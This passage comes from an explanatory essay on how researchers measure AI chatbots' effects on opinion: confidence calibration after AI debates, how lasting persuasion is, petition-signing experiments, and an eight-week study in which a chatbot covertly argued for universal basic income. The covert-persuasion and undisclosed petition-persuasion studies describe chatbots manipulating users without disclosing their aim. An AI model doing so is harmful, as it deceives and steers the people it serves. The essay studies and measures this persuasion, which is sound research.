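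(These scores may not be comparable with those of Rahman and colleagues. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both possible answers, which doubles the score on a question with two options.)

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants set the slider before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research. A random half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they might look into.

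The list didn't help. Participants who received it got 73 per cent right and the others 74 per cent, close to the model's own 75 per cent. Ten people who worked without any AI got 73 per cent. More worryingly, research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Without the third slider setting, we could not tell from the first and last whether the misplaced confidence came from the model or from the research.

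Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which web pages are misleading. Showing some participants the opposite answer before they do the same research would help separate the two explanations.

### More confidence without more accuracy

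Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. Participants on Prolific chose between two statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. The AI debaters and the single adviser were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

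Each participant judged only one debate or spoke to only one adviser. In a third version, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |

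People's confidence rose by 16 points after they consulted a single adviser, compared with about 10 after a debate, but those with the single adviser were not right more often. The confidence ratings alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the single adviser helped most. The improvement in accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). In the third version, the final accuracy of 58.4 per cent could easily be due to chance.

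The debate group started with accuracy below 50 per cent, so people who guessed both times would have raised it a little. But 19 of those who started out wrong (35 per cent) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of those who started out right (11 per cent) switched to the wrong one. Guessing alone would be unlikely to produce that difference.

The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker. The two groups ended 9 percentage points apart, which chance could easily produce with so few people. The debate group improved by 19 points more, but it also started with more wrong answers to correct.

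Carro and colleagues then tested whether confidence after a debate could identify the answers worth trusting. They combined the 92 people in the debate group with others who had judged a debate before discussing it. Overall, 61.3 per cent of answers were right. This rose to 74.0 per cent for answers with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0 per cent for those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6 per cent of answers had a confidence of 85 or more.

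These people rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", not as a probability, so we can't treat 85 as an 85 per cent chance of being right and conclude that they were overconfident. The result shows only that higher ratings went with more correct answers.

Even when a question has a correct answer, confidence doesn't always track accuracy. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a 2026 paper on predicting A/B tests, 15 practitioners judged which of two versions of a web page or product had done better with real users. All had at least two years' experience of running such tests, but their high-confidence answers were right only 49.3 per cent of the time. A researcher who wants to use confidence as a sign of accuracy therefore has to check that it is one for the task in question.

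Talking to other people can also raise confidence without improving answers. Some of Carro and colleagues' participants discussed the question in small groups after judging the debate. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 during the discussion, while the share who answered correctly went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

All these checks also depend on the researchers having the right answers. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts verified them. A wrong entry in the answer key would make a well-informed judge look misled.

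### From facts back to opinions

A correct answer lets researchers tell whether a rise in confidence is justified. They can't do this for Ana's rating, because no outcome will settle whether parents ought to use trackers. Even if her confidence were perfectly calibrated on questions about COVID-19, her 4 out of 5 on trackers might reflect how clear she is about her own view, or how much she cares about it. But researchers can ask separately about the facts behind her opinion, such as how often trackers help to find missing children, and check whether the debate made her beliefs about those facts more accurate.

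A group can also be well calibrated even when its members use the scale differently. Suppose Farah and Goran each answer ten questions with 80 per cent confidence. Farah gets all ten right and Goran gets six. Together they are right on 16 of 20, or 80 per cent, so they look perfectly calibrated as a pair. But Farah is too cautious and Goran is too confident, so if both say 80 per cent on another question, her answer deserves more trust than his.

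Detecting such differences takes many answers per person. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates completed about nine sessions each. A perfectly calibrated judge who said 80 per cent nine times would get all nine right 13 per cent of the time, and five or fewer right 9 per cent of the time, so she could easily look like Farah or Goran by chance. The 48 questions per person in Recchia and colleagues' second study would show these differences more reliably, at least for people who used only a few different probabilities.

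A study about opinions could use this method by adding factual questions with the same confidence scale. If a participant is right less often when they report higher confidence, they may be reading the scale backwards, and the researcher could check their ratings on the debate topic more closely.

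## Whether changed ratings last, guide action and appear in ordinary use

If the debate made Ana less sure about GPS trackers, she should still be less sure next month, and she may be less likely to buy one. Researchers can check both without knowing whether trackers are a good idea. They can also check whether a chatbot changes people's ratings when they use it for their own purposes rather than debate it for pay.

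### Asking again a month later

Minutes after a debate, Ana may still have the chatbot's last argument in her head, or be tired of defending herself. Most such passing influences will be gone a month later, so a rating at that point is better evidence that her opinion has changed. Researchers usually report

share remaining = treatment effect at the follow-up ÷ treatment effect right after the conversation.

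They need a comparison group at both times, because news can also change people's opinions within a month.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the effect was about as large after two months. Later studies of political opinions found that the effects faded much more.

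In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked British participants three questions about a policy and averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Participants then talked to GPT-4o or read a 200-word message it had written. The researchers asked the same questions right afterwards and again a month later.

| What participants did | Effect right afterwards | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
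|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to GPT-4o about one of ten policies | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 36% |
| Talked to GPT-4o about a policy from a much larger set | 8.99 points | 3.75 points | 42% |
| Read a message about one of the ten policies | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 50% |

All three effects were still clearly above zero after a month, but an average can't show how the remaining change was spread across people. If 40 per cent of an effect remains, everyone may have kept 40 per cent of their shift, or four people in ten may have kept all of theirs and the rest none.

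The conversation's advantage over the message fell from nearly three points right afterwards to about 0.2 points a month later, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). Someone using the immediate ratings to choose between a chatbot and a leaflet could therefore overestimate what the chatbot adds. But the follow-up estimates are imprecise, so a lasting advantage of about a point is still possible.

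### Dropout and remembered answers

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues sensibly compared the same people at both times, but some people don't come back for a follow-up, so the result describes only those who did. Suppose a debate moves everyone by 10 points, and the half who return have kept 4 points of that change. Among them, 40 per cent of the change remains, but if the others kept nothing, the share for the whole group is 20 per cent.

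Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how much dropout could affect their estimate of lasting change. Before the 2024 US presidential election, participants talked for about eight minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation, and again more than a month later. Lin and colleagues estimated that 34 per cent of the immediate change remained. About 16 per cent of participants didn't return, and if all of them had gone back to their first rating, the figure would be 25 per cent. Some of the change remains even under that assumption, which is probably too pessimistic, so dropout alone can't explain the result.

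A bigger problem with the 34 per cent figure is how Lin and colleagues estimated it. They looked at whether the people whose ratings changed most right after the conversation also showed the largest changes a month later, adjusting for the first rating, rather than dividing one treatment effect by another. In their simulations, this method was much better at detecting a lasting effect than comparing the two groups at follow-up. But the simulations left out the random error that real people's first two ratings contain.

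Suppose a voter's true preference is 60, but he carelessly answers 50 the first time. He answers 60 after the conversation and 60 a month later. His rating has risen by 10 points on both occasions, which looks like persuasion that lasted perfectly, although he never changed his mind. If nobody's opinion changed and all errors were independent, the method would find that 50 per cent of the "effect" remained. Adjusting for the first rating lowers this, but only to

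*r* ÷ (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the reliability of the ratings. With a reliability of 0.80, that is 44 per cent. The errors in two ratings given eight minutes apart are probably similar, which makes the problem smaller. Even so, 34 per cent isn't good evidence of lasting persuasion by itself.

Comparing the two groups directly at follow-up avoids this problem because it relies on random assignment. This comparison suggests that 26 per cent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero. After a month, people who had heard the case for Harris were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, almost the same gap as right after the conversation, but the effect on intentions to vote for Trump had vanished. Some of the persuasion may well have lasted, but the study was too small to establish how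 much.

A follow-up, even a disguised one like Walter's, also repeats a question that people have already answered twice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues may have made those answers unusually memorable, because in the first session they showed participants both of their ratings, told them how their attitude had changed and asked them to explain why. Someone who has written down a reason for moving from 40 to 55 may be more likely to stay at 55. The debriefing could have had the opposite effect, because the researchers used it to tell participants that the model was designed to be persuasive and to encourage them to reflect on any influence it had on them. Neither the request for an explanation nor the debriefing would follow an ordinary chat.

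Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tracked an effect for longer. In July 2026, they paid American voters to discuss social media with a chatbot, which argued to some participants that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations while the discussions were under way and by 0.10 three weeks later. The difference was 0.06 to 0.08 in surveys five to eight weeks after the first, and 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero, after nine weeks.

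The change in one specific belief lasted better than the change in overall opinion. After eight weeks, people who had heard the one-sided case were still less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This pilot wasn't preregistered, and it tested a different kind of persuasion from open debate. But it suggests that any change remaining after one month may continue to fade.

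### From ratings to signatures

People can change a rating without doing anything differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They assigned British adults to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7 before and after a conversation of about seven minutes. In most groups, the chatbot tried to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The comparison group had a placebo conversation on a subject such as recycling.

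Participants who wanted to sign could then go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who completed every step.

The first study had 8,000 participants, and the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The second had 9,950 participants and used some different petitions and models, and the increase was 19.7 points. Support for the petitions also increased, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second study.

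On average, ratings and signatures moved in the same direction, but the ratings poorly predicted which conversations produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

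Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue raised support the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A campaign that chose its strategy by support ratings would therefore have picked the worst one for collecting signatures. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act, increased signing by 23.7 points. All eight strategies clearly increased signing, including some that had no significant effect on support.

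Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on few conditions. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight conditions, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. A moderate relationship is still possible, especially since chance errors in the estimated effects tend to push such correlations towards zero. The correlations also compare versions of a conversation, not individual people, so someone whose support rises could still be more likely to sign.

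The mismatch probably arose because the conversations affected different people in different ways. In exploratory analyses, support rose mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition before, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Lin and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the American election, where chatbots mostly changed the preferences of the other candidate's supporters but mostly increased the stated likelihood of voting among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate.

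A change score can therefore overstate or understate the effect on what people do. Ana may drop from 4 to 3 and still buy a tracker, because 3 is sure enough for her. Another parent may stay at 5, for a change score of zero, but order a tracker that evening after the chatbot asks when she plans to.

A signature is also an imperfect measure. The chatbot had just urged people to sign, so some may have signed to be agreeable. Nobody had discussed the petition with the comparison group, so part of the effect may come from hearing about the cause and being asked to sign, and a leaflet might have some of the same effect.

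Signing a petition also takes little effort. Participants in the first study could raise money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times, and the persuasive conversation led to only 2.3 more clicks on average. That difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

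### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

While everyone assigned to the debate group in an experiment has a debate, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla wanted to know what a chatbot could do if it had to wait for a suitable moment in someone's everyday use.

Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined the study. Participants used a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice conversations and other features familiar from ChatGPT. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

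| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against their view when it could do so naturally | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | No persuasion | Argued against their view |
| Comparison | 1,106 | No persuasion | Unrelated topic |

The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They told the covert chatbot to bring it up at most once per conversation and to make its case in one or two sentences. Participants in all groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

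In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income on five-point scales, had a conversation with a chatbot and answered the questions again. Velez and colleagues measured the covert effect by comparing the covert group's answers from before this conversation with those of the other two groups. They measured the overt effect by comparing the overt group's answers from after the conversation with those of the comparison group.

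Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while one overt conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). If support for a basic income of $1,500 a month were counted as a vote for it, covert persuasion would have raised its vote share by about 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

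The covert effect was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test (95 per cent confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069). None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed a detectable effect.

### Why the tenfold gap doesn't measure demand effects

The overt and covert treatments differed in much more than how obvious they were, so comparing them can't establish that the covert result was real persuasion and the rest of the overt result was politeness. Participants did see the two chatbots differently. They rated the overt one 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" than the comparison group rated its placebo conversation. Ratings of the covert chatbot differed from those of the ordinary version by only 0.13 standard deviations.

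Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. Velez and colleagues then gave all groups an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money. This helped, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never saw a mention. Even when the chatbot did mention basic income, it sometimes did not argue the intended side.

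Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives the effect on those who were reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

The exact estimate is 0.068 standard deviations, or 0.09 points on the five-point scale, if the covert instruction made no difference to people who never encountered the argument. Under that assumption, the overt effect is about five times as large as the covert one, rather than ten times.

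The covert arguments were also much shorter. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who encountered the intended argument did so in two or three conversations on average, spread over eight weeks. Those conversations were mainly about other topics, while the overt one was only about basic income.

Timing also made a difference. People in the overt group gave their ratings right after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks before giving theirs. If the overt effect faded as much as GPT-4o's effect did in the British follow-up, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, only about twice the estimate for people the covert chatbot reached.

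The covert group shows signs of this fading. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who, in the 24 hours before the final survey, had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income. It was 0.059 among people who had one in the previous seven days. This is weak evidence, because people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and the chatbot didn't necessarily use the opening.

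The two groups also gave their ratings under different procedures. The overt group answered the same questions twice in one sitting, with an argument in between, while the covert group answered one of the three questions every week. Earlier answers could therefore have affected the two groups differently.

Demand effects could therefore explain a lot of the gap or none of it. Recognising the overt chatbot's intent to persuade may even have reduced its effect, as disclosing the intent did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. To isolate demand effects, researchers would have to give everyone the same argument at the same time and tell only some people that it was meant to persuade.

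Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The survey would also have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, which would have made the two effects easier to compare.

### How often would such a conversation happen?

Velez and colleagues explain their result by dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The covert chatbot did poorly at both. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and the people it reached changed little. The researchers suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long conversation full of information. The social media pilot fits this explanation, since the same platform had a larger effect when people were paid to discuss the topic.

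They also tested whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would find an opening. The third of the group with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but was no more persuaded. Extra exposure may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect. If every such conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, a difference the study could easily have missed.

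For a whole population of users, the two steps combine:

average effect on all users = share who have the conversation × average effect on those who have it.

A debate experiment estimates how far a conversation moves the people who have it, but not how many people have one. If a conversation moves people by 0.36 standard deviations but only one user in a hundred has it, the average user moves by 0.0036 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who discuss politics with a chatbot at some point must be higher.

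A company could raise the subject more often, but users might notice. Even the restrained covert chatbot made people slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it (0.11 standard deviations for each).

The experiment didn't fully reflect ordinary use either. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited took part, participants were paid to keep chatting, and the consent form warned them that they might see persuasive information. Still, they were probably closer to everyday users than Prolific survey-takers are. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested single conversations about basic income on 1,000 Prolific participants, and opinions moved by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The overt conversation in the main experiment moved opinions much less, by 0.36 standard deviations. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the gap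 suggests that even the effect of an open debate may depend a good deal on who takes part.
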